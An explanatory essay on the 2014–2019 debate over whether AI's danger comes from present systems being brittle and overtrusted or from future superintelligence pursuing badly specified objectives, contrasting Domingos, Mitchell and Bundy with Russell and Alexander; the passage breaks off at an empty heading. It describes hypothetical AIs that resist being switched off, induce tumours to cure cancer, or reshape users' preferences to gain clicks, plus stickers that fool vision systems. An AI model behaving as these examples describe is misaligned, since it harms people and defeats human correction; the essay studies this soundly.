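# How AI-risk advocates answered the claim that AI is "too stupid, not too smart" (2014 to 2019)

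## What critics meant by saying that AI is too stupid, not too smart

Between 2014 and 2019, popular books, newspapers and computer-science journals carried a dispute about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). AI-risk advocates argue that highly capable AI could cause catastrophe and that work on preventing it should start early. Their case had reached a wide audience through *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, was making a similar case. Several other computer scientists and writers said that the machines to fear were instead the ones already in use, because they understood so little.

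The best-known wording comes from Pedro Domingos, a professor at the University of Washington, in *The Master Algorithm* (2015), a popular introduction to machine learning. He wrote that people fear computers will become too clever and seize control, when the actual problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". His department reported him using the line in April 2015 (UW CSE, 2015), and he was still using it three years later.

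"Taken over" is partly a joke, since no machine seized power and people handed over the decisions themselves, mostly without noticing. The book's prologue follows a person through an ordinary day in which learning algorithms sort the email, predict air fares and suggest a place for lunch. They also help to pick stocks for most of the person's mutual funds, and one fund runs entirely on a learning system. In *A world ruled by robots?*, Kwang (2018) interviewed Domingos for the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, and his answers showed what he meant by "stupid". He said people were putting AI in control of important things, although the machines make mistakes, have no common sense and "take you too literally".

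That complaint covers two different faults. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail badly on inputs unlike those its designers built or trained it on. For example, Domingos wrote in his September 2018 Scientific American essay, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, that a program may mistake a person crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag. The second fault, excessive literalness, concerns the system's objective, which is the measure that designers build or train it to increase. A self-driving car told to reach the airport on time at all costs may detect everything around it correctly and still do something appalling. Misalignment is the general name for a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want from it.

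Neither fault does much damage in a system that nobody relies on, so the critics' argument also depends on overtrust, which means giving a system more authority than its reliability warrants. They contrast these overtrusted systems with superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field.

### Other versions of the claim

The fullest technical backing came from Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which the *New York Times* first ran in November 2018. Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, argued that AI programs do not understand their inputs or outputs in any humanlike way, and that their odd mistakes reveal this. Google Translate, for example, translated the "pen" holding a pig as *stylo*, the French for a writing pen. Jia and Liang fooled question-answering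 programs by adding short, irrelevant snippets to the end of the text. When Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos inserted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, vision programs began to misclassify other objects in it. Programs that play a video game at a superhuman level fail when someone changes the background colour or moves the paddle. An attacker can also cause such failures on purpose, for instance with inconspicuous stickers that make a car's vision system misread a stop sign.

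Mitchell concluded that the greatest danger is that people will overtrust AI systems and give them "too much autonomy" without understanding their limits. She quoted Domingos's sentence in support. She gives strong evidence that AI systems are brittle but much weaker evidence that this causes harm, because the serious accidents in the article are hypothetical, such as an airport system that mistakes a traveller for a criminal or a car that misses a pedestrian in unusual light.

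Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that people overtrust AI because they reason by analogy with humans. The article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. When people see a program beat every human at Go, they assume that, like a human champion, it must be clever in other ways too, and they expect it to work outside its narrow expertise. In his view, all software has bugs, but AI is unusual because its narrow intelligence leads some people to expect too much of it. He wanted designers to give each system a model of its own limits, so that it could warn users when a task was beyond its abilities.

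*Rebooting AI* (2019), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, makes the claim more mockingly. In a passage that appears in *AI's Trust Problem*, the investor Matt Turck's notes on the book, they observe that robots still struggle with doorknobs and that Teslas on Autopilot keep running into parked emergency vehicles. Worrying about superintelligence, they suggest, is like worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have done more good. In a jacket endorsement reproduced by the bookseller Fishpond, Domingos praised the book for saying aloud what many AI experts thought. But the critics did not always agree with one another. Davis had called Domingos's own book "often extremely misleading" in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm*, a 2015 review for SIAM News.

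Janelle Shane, an AI researcher and blogger, emphasized AI's literalness more than its brittleness. In her 2019 TED talk, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, she said the danger is that machines do exactly what people ask, not that they rebel. Her book of the same year, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, puts the brainpower of current systems at roughly that of a worm, according to a review on Kara.Reviews. Such systems often solve the wrong problem, or solve the right one in a silly way. Shane's examples are mostly funny, but she also pointed to serious consequences. Science Friday's *Weird Artificial Intelligence*, the page for a radio interview with her, mentions tumour detection and whether a self-driving car stops in time for a pedestrian.

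### Three claims in one

These authors agree about a lot, but they do not all assert the same thing. The "too stupid" claim runs together three statements:

- (a) Present AI systems are unreliable, and people trust them too much.
- (b) This is where the harm from AI comes from.
- (c) Worry about superintelligence is therefore misplaced.

The conclusion in (c) doesn't follow without another premise. Today's systems could cause harm because they are brittle and overtrusted, and a far more capable system could still prove dangerous later for a different reason. The critics' writings contain two candidates for the missing premise. One is that superintelligence is so remote that nobody needs to plan for it yet. The other is that machines, however capable they become, will pursue only the goals that people set for them.

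Bundy asserted (c) outright. He called superhuman intelligence a "very remote threat" and complained that attention to it was obscuring a real one. Unlike the other critics, he said that dumb machines endanger individual people "but not humanity" as a whole. He allowed an exception for the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the Reagan administration proposed in 1983. Under it, satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles within seconds, too fast for any human to intervene. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start the very war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had raised false alarms over a moonrise and a flock of geese, but people had been there to stop the retaliation.

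This exception seems larger than Bundy made it. If a dumb machine can threaten everyone once people give it control of the wrong weapons, the size of the danger depends on what they connect it to, and the machine's stupidity does not limit the damage.

Domingos also asserted (c), but he could not rely only on the claim that human-level AI was far away. His book looks forward to a "master algorithm" that could learn anything the data allow, and he told Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All* that he saw no fundamental limit on how intelligent computers can be, apart from the limits on what anyone can predict or do. He did say in Scientific American that machines able to do everything people do were very distant, if they ever came, but in that essay he argued mainly that AI systems obey people. He wrote that they have "no will of their own". People set the goals, which stay fixed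 while the system gets better at reaching them, and people can check that the results satisfy their aims and that the system has broken none of its constraints. He argued that an AI is no more likely to turn on its makers than a hand is to slap its owner, and so "the more powerful we can make them, the better".

The same essay warns about plastic bags and over-literal cars, which fits badly with its reassurance that people choose the goals. Literal obedience would be a minor nuisance if people reliably checked that a machine's output matched what they wanted. If they do not, the fact that they chose the goal is much less comforting. Domingos's department, UW CSE, had been more cautious in 2015. In its summary of a newspaper feature on him and his colleague Dan Weld, it said that "strong" AI, with multipurpose intelligence, was a long way off but would require safeguards, though it did not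 attribute the point to either man.

Marcus and Davis held a softer form of (c). They compared worrying about AI risk now to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, which would have been several centuries too early, although traffic accidents did eventually kill a great many people. In its description of their book *Rebooting AI*, Penguin Random House likewise promised freedom from worry about machine overlords only "if we are wise along the way". Davis had gone further in a review for SIAM News, where he criticised Domingos on many points but agreed with him that there was no danger of computers developing their own goals and exterminating or enslaving people.

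Mitchell's 2018 article mostly stops at (a) and (b). She ranked overtrust above superintelligence as a danger and expected forecasts of imminent human-level AI to fail, but she did not argue that a superintelligent system would be safe. She addressed superintelligence directly only in an October 2019 article. Shane's talk also stops short of (c), at least as its summary presents it. She dismissed the idea that AI would rebel, but a person can do that and still worry about a very capable machine that does exactly what someone asked.

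Even (b) had less support among the critics than the slogan suggests. Domingos wrote in Scientific American that the central worry was misuse by the people who control AI, such as criminals and authoritarian governments. That danger would grow as the machines became more competent. According to InfoQ's *Book Review*, Marcus and Davis thought the greatest danger was that AI's potential for good would go unrealised.

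### The critics' best case

The critics' position has considerable merit, because much of the harm they pointed to could be observed. Cars had crashed in situations their designers had not foreseen, and Bundy could cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which fast, secret and competing trading programs contributed to a financial collapse. Engineers can study such failures and test remedies for them, which they could not do for a system that did not exist.

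The critics could also argue that more intelligence would make AI safer. A program that really understood what a pedestrian is would not confuse one with a plastic bag, and a program with common sense would know that "at all costs" is a figure of speech. Domingos told Financial Sense that computers already make many decisions for people, and that people are better off if those computers are more intelligent. Marcus and Davis also wanted machines with common sense and deep understanding, although according to InfoQ their proposals for safe AI also included good engineering, human values and regulation. If this is right, fear of capable machines could hold back the research that would make present ones safer.

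The critics saw no known design that led to general intelligence. Bundy rejected the idea that intelligence is a single scale, like IQ, on which machines overtake mice and then people. He preferred to think of it as a space with many dimensions, in which AI systems have very high skill in a narrow area and none elsewhere. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board, and its Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not play chess. Researchers generally thought that joining such programs with a switch that sends each task to the right specialist would not reproduce the way people combine different kinds of thinking. Research on commonsense reasoning had advanced in places, but many problems remained intractable.

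Bundy doubted that anyone would have much reason to build general intelligence, though he did not think it impossible in principle. Borrowing a comparison from the cognitive scientist Maggie Boden, he noted that people now understand how birds fly but still build aeroplanes, because an ever more accurate artificial bird would cost more and add little. He expected many kinds of specialised machines instead. Mitchell, drawing on her decades in the field, also thought human-level AI was far off. Earlier predictions of its imminent arrival had failed, and in her article she was certain that a forecast by Shane Legg, chief scientist at the AI company DeepMind, of human-level AI by the mid-2020s would fail too. She thought that bigger networks and more data were probably the wrong approach, and that the field should return to studying intelligence itself.

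Attention is also limited, and Bundy complained that worry about clever machines draws it away from dumb ones. AI-risk advocates disputed that charge. Together, these points make a reasonable case for giving priority to harm that people can see, working on it with existing tools, and expecting that work to bring better machines.

### What Bostrom and Russell were warning of

Bostrom and Russell worried that a very capable system would pursue an objective its designers had specified badly. They did not predict that machines would turn evil or acquire a will of their own. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine with the harmless-sounding goal of making paper clips takes control of every resource it can reach, including those people need to live, because this lets it make more paper clips. Russell stressed that designers cannot write down everything people care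 about. A 2020 Quanta Magazine article about his concern, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem*, has a title close to Shane's warning, and one of its examples is equally mundane. People who are asked what they want from a self-driving car will say collision avoidance, the researcher Dorsa Sadigh remarked, but a car with only that objective could meet it by never leaving the garage.

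An AI-risk advocate can therefore accept (a), and can also accept (b) if it describes only the harm AI does now, not all the harm it could ever do. Only (c) contradicts Bostrom and Russell, and the critics rarely put it to them directly. Bundy's article, Mitchell's 2018 article and Domingos's *Scientific American* essay mention neither man. Bundy was answering Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, while Domingos was answering Kurzweil and Hollywood. Domingos's argument from obedience works well against a film robot that comes to hate humans, but much less well against the paper-clip machine, which never departs from the goal its makers gave it.

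## Russell's reply: the same design fault does harm whether machines are weak or strong

The paper-clip machine in the thought experiment is dangerous because it sticks to its goal. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argued that researchers already design real AI the same way, and that this design is faulty whether it produces a crude program that picks posts for a social network or a future superintelligence. If he was right, some of the harm that AI does now is an early case of the catastrophe he feared, and people who worry about one have reason to worry about the other.

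### The standard model

Russell says AI researchers have always considered a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so humans give them a fixed objective to optimise. Russell calls this the standard model. Other fields do much the same. Control engineers design systems for jumbo jets and insulin pumps to minimise a cost function, which typically measures how far the system has strayed from the behaviour they want. Statisticians write learning algorithms that minimise a loss function, which penalises wrong predictions.

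This scheme includes no check on whether the objective is the right one. A machine can be highly intelligent by the definition and still be a disaster for the people who built it, which is why Russell thinks the field has misdefined success.

Russell next argues that people cannot state their objectives completely. He credits the point to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, after seeing Arthur Samuel's draughts program learn to play far better than Samuel did, Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and his family. Quanta Magazine reported his view that a complete objective would need to include every goal, exception and caveat,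 each with the correct weight, and that people don't know what all of these are.

If a machine can gain a little of what its objective includes by giving up a great deal of what the objective leaves out, it will make the trade, because the loss does not affect its score. Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car whose passenger wants to reach the airport as fast as possible. Taking this literally, the car would drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic, and may push other cars aside at the terminal. With enough further conditions, it would eventually drive roughly like a skilled human in a hurry. Domingos had used nearly the same example the year before.

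Finally, Russell argued that the damage grows with the machine's power. He said two limits had protected people from badly chosen objectives. Machines could not do much, and they had little scope to affect the world because most AI work concerned toy problems in laboratories. Someone who had chosen the wrong objective could usually switch the machine off, fix it and try again. People would lose that protection with a sufficiently capable machine, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, the machine would therefore adopt staying on as an instrumental subgoal, meaning something it pursues because it helps with the main objective.

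Russell's two examples of what might follow are deliberately extreme, and in both the system does what people asked. In one, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the biomedical literature within hours and, within weeks, induces tumours in every living human so that it can test millions of compounds at once. In the other, people ask a system to reverse ocean acidification, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

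I find the first two steps hard to dispute, at least as a description of how people build and instruct such systems. The last step needs more support because it assumes that designers will keep using fixed objectives as their machines become more capable, and will give those machines enough scope to do great harm. Critics could reject either assumption and still accept the point of the Midas story.

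Russell wanted designers to replace the fixed objective, not to keep machines weak. In his proposal, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, because their objection would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. Under the standard model, though, he thought it was a mistake to say "the more intelligent the better", which is almost exactly what Domingos had said about making AI more powerful.

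### How a better optimiser can do more harm

Russell's main present-day example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. These algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", he writes, but they influence billions of people. Their designers typically set them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the algorithm presents. Russell says that changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, achieves this better than showing them things they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

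An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a feed runs for ten rounds and can show a user one of two items. Item A earns 5 clicks in every round. Item B earns 4 clicks in each of the first three rounds. By then it has changed the user, and it earns 12 clicks in each of the remaining seven rounds. Suppose also that the change is bad for the user, who would have refused it if asked.

| Rounds completed | Total clicks from A | Total clicks from B |
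|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 50 | 96 |

A short-sighted system compares only the next round's clicks, 5 for A and 4 for B, so it picks A every time. It finishes with 50 clicks and leaves the user alone. A far-sighted system compares the totals for all ten rounds and picks B, which gets 96. Both systems have the same objective, which doesn't include harming the user. The more capable one does more damage because it is better at getting clicks. It doesn't need much foresight, since B overtakes A in the fourth round.

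The designers could try to repair the objective by subtracting points for each of the seven rounds in which the feed serves a changed user. B still wins with 54 points if they subtract 6 a round, but loses to A with 47 if they subtract 7. So they need to know roughly how bad the change is, measured in clicks, and people find that kind of number hard to supply.

The example shows only that the mechanism is coherent, because I chose numbers that make B worth the wait and assumed that B harms the user. Russell's argument was weaker on the factual question of whether real feeds resemble the far-sighted system.

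### Do real feeds change people?

Russell presented the click-through story as fact. He wrote that its consequences included the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He acknowledged that the code had "a helping hand from some humans" and called the episode a foretaste of what a wrong objective could do in a more intelligent machine.

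This combines several claims. Feeds might make people more extreme even if no algorithm has learned to do this to get clicks. A program that ranks posts by the chance of an immediate click is like the short-sighted system above. It may well change its users, but only as a side effect, and making its predictions more accurate would not make it choose posts in order to change them. To behave like the far-sighted system, a program has to learn from consequences that arrive much later. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, can do this, and Russell attributes the problem to reinforcement-learning algorithms. By 2018 Facebook had at least experimented with using reinforcement learning to manage its notifications.

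An algorithm with an incentive to change people may not succeed in changing them. The effect of any one post on a person's politics is probably small and hard to separate from everything else in that person's life, while the gain from showing things the person already likes is immediate. A present-day algorithm might therefore never learn that changing users leads to more clicks. It is also easy to mistake new information for new preferences. If a feed introduces someone to a video channel and they watch all of it, their clicks have become more predictable, but they may have liked that kind of thing all along.

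Scott Alexander (2020) was on Russell's side but was among those who doubted the evidence. He praised the book warmly in *Book Review: Human Compatible*, published on Slate Star Codex, the blog where he had been discussing AI risk for years, but he was uneasy about Russell's treatment of present harms. On radicalisation, he cited a study that found social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and recent studies that found YouTube's recommendations did not naturally radicalise viewers and might even do the opposite. He thought that fears about faked videos, biased algorithms and job losses also went beyond the evidence.

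His own evidence was fairly weak. He warned that the work on populism was correlational, and he had heard people say that YouTube's earlier algorithms, which the studies did not cover, were much worse. Companies also keep changing their feeds, so a finding about one platform in 2019 may not hold for another platform or a later year. I think this evidence shows that Russell stated a disputed causal claim too confidently, but it doesn't show that the claim was false.

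Alexander worried that advocates who endorsed every scare about AI could lose their credibility before they needed it most. Some people dismiss global warming because climatologists once worried about global cooling. He said they are wrong about the history, but that in 2040 someone might dismiss warnings about superintelligence because AI scientists had once panicked about faked videos, and that person might have a point. He then partly withdrew the objection because he doubted that society punishes people for having been wrong, but he still disliked relying on claims that might not be accurate. In the first comment under the review, Zack M. Davis gave another reason for caution. If writers report the evidence that actually convinced them, readers can combine it with whatever else they know and decide for themselves.

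This matters especially for Russell's argument because he needed present cases to show that the later danger extends a problem that already exists. He could have used a more modest example. People often click on things they later regret spending time on, and a feed that maximises clicks will show them more of those things, even if it never changes anybody's preferences. That is already misalignment, and it requires no claims about fascism or NATO. However, it is a much less alarming example of the danger, and it doesn't show that a more capable system would do greater harm.

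### Misread signs and wrong objectives

Russell's argument about feeds does not apply to many of the critics' examples, such as Mitchell's stop sign with stickers on it and Domingos's plastic bag. A car that runs over a pedestrian because it mistook them for a bag may have had a good objective, such as getting its passenger home without hitting anyone. It failed to achieve that objective, so by Russell's definition it was not intelligent enough.

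One could reply that the objective was wrong here too. Engineers train a vision system to minimise its errors on labelled pictures, but they want it to work on the road, even when a sign has stickers on it. Russell counts loss functions as part of the standard model, so he could describe the stop sign as another case of an objective that leaves something out. But if every failure counts as a wrong objective, the last step of his argument, that a wrong objective does more harm as machines become more capable, no longer holds. A car becomes safer as it gets better at recognising stop signs, even though a feed may become worse as it gets better at collecting clicks.

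That suggests a rough test for any harm, which is whether it would shrink or grow if the system got better at the task its designers set. The harm from misread signs, bad translations and most of Mitchell's other examples would shrink. The airport car and the click-maximising feed might well do more harm. Domingos had complained of both literalness and brittleness, and Russell's argument mostly doesn't address the brittleness.

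Russell did give some attention to unreliable systems. In a chapter on the misuses of AI, he describes how airlines gradually handed computers their flight schedules, crew allocation and rebooking, until people no longer understood the whole system in any depth. A single computer glitch in April 2018 caused delays or cancellations for 15,000 flights in Europe. He also cites the "flash crash" of 2010, as Bundy had, and says that trading algorithms wiped out $1 trillion in a few minutes for reasons that are still not well understood. Both are good examples of overtrust, but he uses them to discuss how much authority people should hand to machines and does not trace them to a badly chosen objective.

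Russell's remarks on driving show that he worried more about superintelligent systems than about weak ones. He says that self-driving systems are not very intelligent and that their effects are local, so engineers can anticipate many of the ways they might fail. Simulators and test drives with professional drivers will reveal others. Some will appear only once the cars are on public roads "and something weird happens". Mitchell considered these weird cases the main danger, but Russell mentions them to set up a contrast with superintelligent systems, for which there would be no simulators and no second attempts.

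The two sides are closest on scope. The feed in Russell's example is a weak program that has enormous reach because companies gave it billions of users. This is more or less what Domingos meant when he said that stupid computers had already taken over the world. Russell could accept that description of the present, but he disagreed with Domingos about what would happen if someone made the program cleverer and kept its objective and reach the same.

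### The chapter on the AI debate

Russell also devoted a whole chapter to people who thought that he was worrying about nothing, so one might expect to find a direct answer to the "too stupid" claim there. He sorts their objections into denials that there is a problem, reasons for not working on it, and quick solutions. Some of the denials are very weak. Under the heading "Instantly regrettable remarks", he lists five arguments from well-known AI researchers, whom he declines to name:

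- Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.
- Horses are stronger than people, and nobody demands proof that horses are safe.
- Machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will.
- Nothing physical can be infinite, so intelligence cannot be either.
- Nobody worries about black holes appearing near the Earth.

Russell answers each in a line or two. He replies to the last, for example, that if most physicists were trying to make such black holes, people would ask them whether it was safe. In October 2019 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran an article adapted from the chapter under the title *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In it he listed three of the five and said that such arguments "hardly merit refutation". He was probably right, but readers learn little about the strength of the sceptics'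 case from its worst examples.

His answer to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, is more relevant to the critics in this dispute. Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell agrees that it makes no sense to ask whether the Google search engine is more intelligent than AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. But he points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees either. Even so, the chimpanzees' survival depends on humans.

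Bundy had also rejected a single scale of intelligence. Russell was not writing about him, but his point that the lack of a scale does not protect the weaker party applies to that part of Bundy's case too. The chimpanzee example does not address Bundy's other doubts, about whether engineers knew how to build general intelligence or had much reason to.

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. When to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the danger will arrive, and people cannot say in advance how long they will need. He also says Ng's comparison is wrong, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies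 and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He says a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

I think the asteroid example refutes the idea that a distant danger can never justify work today. It is less effective against Marcus and Davis's comparison with fourteenth-century traffic accidents. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers know enough physics to begin designing a response, but nobody in the fourteenth century could have done anything useful about cars. The example shows that people should start early if early work can help, but Russell still had to show that it could. He tried to do so by proposing machines that are uncertain about human preferences.

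Russell could not say when the danger would arrive. He thought that superintelligence still needed several breakthroughs and was quite unlikely within the next few years, but that breakthroughs are hard to predict. His example was nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next morning, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This is only one case, and Russell's own history of AI includes others in which the expected progress did not come. Enthusiasm for the field collapsed in the late 1960s and again after the boom of the 1980s, both times because the machines "just weren't smart enough".

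Other objections in the chapter concern what people should do about the risk. Some said that nobody can control research. Russell pointed to biologists, who agreed on limits for genetic engineering in the 1970s and have largely refrained from altering the human germline. Others complained that talk of risk neglects AI's benefits. He replied that unmanaged risks destroy benefits, and gave the example of the Chernobyl disaster, after which new nuclear plants came into service at about a tenth of the previous rate. This argument should have appealed to Marcus and Davis, who also feared losing AI's benefits. Russell also considered sealing a superintelligent system in a box and letting it only answer questions. He saw serious difficulties with the idea, but said he would recommend it as a stopgap if superintelligence were certain to arrive within a decade.

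Russell concluded that the sceptics had failed to explain why superintelligent systems "will necessarily remain under human control", and had not even tried to explain why nobody would ever build one. This demanded more than Bundy's argument required. Bundy needed to show only that other dangers deserved more attention, not that superintelligence was impossible or certain to be safe. Alexander, who admired the chapter, noticed that Russell was defending a modest claim, roughly that machines will become smarter than people at some point if technology keeps advancing, and that "maybe we should worry about this". That claim is hard to refute, but it settles very little about priorities. Russell ends the chapter with a joke of Alexander's in which the sceptics and the believers both turn out to want a couple of bright people to start work on the problem and nobody to panic.

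Russell does not mention the "too stupid" claim itself in the chapter, nor does he mention Domingos, Bundy, Mitchell, Marcus or Shane. He had little chance to answer Marcus's and Shane's books, which came out the same year as his, but Domingos's line had been in print since 2015 and Bundy's article since 2017.

Russell came closest to addressing the claim when he quoted a *Popular Science* article, which said that genuine AI researchers, who struggle to make systems "that work at all, much less work too well", were not worried about superintelligence. He replied that the article relied on four researchers, all of whom had said in their interviews that the long-term safety of AI was important. He added that Alan Turing, Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who had all raised concerns, were hardly unqualified to discuss the subject. He answered the claim that the experts were unworried, but not the point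 that they were having trouble getting their systems to work.

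## The reply that critics offered a false choice

Russell argues in his book that present and future harms share a cause. A shorter reply, which does not depend on a shared cause, is that one thing being dangerous now does not imply that another will be safe later. Finding faulty wiring in a house, for example, does not show that the house is safe from floods.

This reply challenges only part (c) of the "too stupid" claim, that worry about superintelligence is misplaced. Domingos's sentence is open to this reply because he contrasted a danger people imagine with one he considered real. But the advocates who made it were answering other people. Russell and a co-author used it against an argument about dates, and Scott Alexander against an essay about capitalism. Alexander's essay shows why the reply works less well against Domingos and Bundy.

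### Etzioni's 25 years

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked AI researchers one question, when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that these researchers saw no threat.

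Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should ignore every catastrophe that most experts place more than 25 years away, and pointed out that this rule would also dismiss much of the danger from climate change. They added that Bostrom had never claimed a breakthrough was near. He even thought the experts he surveyed had given too little weight to late dates.

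They also objected that Etzioni's survey did not mention danger, whereas Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers how human-level AI would turn out. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Since "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction, the result supports Bostrom less than it first appears to, but it does at least concern the right question.

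In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that time would settle the remaining differences. He did not defend his inference that superintelligence was "not a threat" because it was "more than 25 years" away. Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant date alone cannot justify that conclusion. But their comparison with climate change, like the asteroid comparison in Russell's later book, assumes that early work can help.

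### Alexander against Chiang

In December 2017, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay on BuzzFeed, "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism". The blog kottke.org excerpted it in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*. Chiang starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries but destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. He suggests that technologists believe such stories because their own companies already behave this way, pursuing growth and ignoring whatever it damages. He accepts that their fear is probably genuine, but thinks it reflects their inability "to conceive of moderation as a virtue" rather than a real threat.

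Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed that capitalism and a superintelligent machine are alike. Evolution optimises for reproduction and capitalism for money, and a superintelligent machine might pursue its goal with the same disregard for everything else that people value. But he rejected this likeness as evidence that the machine is not a danger. He compared the argument to calling the Pentagon budget a black hole. Astronomers were unsure for a long time whether black holes existed, and nobody thought that telling them the *real* black hole was the Pentagon budget would help them find out.

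He thought Chiang's reasoning was worse than that, because companies and dangerous AIs would work in similar ways, which makes the likeness more than a metaphor. Fusion power plants, if anyone builds them, will resemble stars for a similar reason. It would be very odd to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that we will therefore never have fusion power. The likeness arguably suggests the opposite, since a process that already runs somewhere is at least known to be possible.

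Alexander, a psychiatrist, was just as critical of the idea that technologists were projecting their own faults onto machines. He compared this reasoning to that of amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must secretly hate them herself, and are astonished when the husband turns out to be abusing them. He argued that anyone can invent such an explanation for any belief, and made one up for black holes, in which Einstein imagined stars that swallow everything around them because star physicists like him help science departments swallow money that should go to the humanities. He also said that Chiang had the history wrong, because the worry came from Bostrom in Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley took it up later. He noted that many Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, but nobody would accept Hollywood's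 record of sexual harassment as a reason to doubt the climate science.

In *Two excellent contemporary writers*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) admired the work of both Chiang and Alexander but sided entirely with Alexander. He summarised Chiang as saying that only capitalism poses a real danger, because capitalism exists at present and superintelligent AI does not. Häggström called that conclusion "a non sequitur".

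Some of Alexander's own readers were less impressed by his rebuttal. One, posting as komponisto, said that Chiang's essay was about capitalism and did not argue against AI being dangerous at all. On this reading, Chiang says capitalism is dangerous for the same sort of reasons that make billionaires fear AI, which would not reassure anyone about AI. Another reader said the rebuttal missed the point and that people should worry about both. Chiang does deny, in the passage about moderation, that the fears reflect a real threat, which counts against these readers. But they were right that this denial was not his essay's main purpose.

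Other readers objected that Alexander had not given any reason to think AI was dangerous. One found the post no more persuasive than a bare request to trust him, and said that refuting Chiang's argument did not make Chiang's conclusion false. Alexander replied in the comments that he would answer an argument about the substance if Chiang ever made one, and linked to an introduction he had written earlier. That reader then found such an argument in Chiang's essay, which said that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could equally well be a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in abstract theorems. Several commenters answered in Alexander's place. One said that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be rash to assume that most of them are safe to live beside. Another said that a harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory would do nothing to stop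 a different machine elsewhere.

Chiang was not making the "too stupid" claim. He feared companies that are very good at getting what they want, while Domingos feared programs that are bad at interpreting what people want. Alexander's logical point that one danger does not rule out another still applies to the "too stupid" claim, but his attack on projection does not, because the critics who made that claim based it on how software behaves, not on what billionaires are like.

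The comparison with black holes also becomes much less persuasive, because the failings of present AI are some guide to future AI in a way that the Pentagon budget is not a guide to astronomy. Engineers build each generation of systems with what they learned from the last. That a few stickers could fool the best programs of 2018 was therefore a reason to think superintelligence was not close. Mitchell and Bundy both argued roughly this way. Their argument was relevant to the advocates' concern, and an advocate who wanted to answer it had to explain why the stupidity of present machines was a poor guide to the future.

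### As smart as a rat

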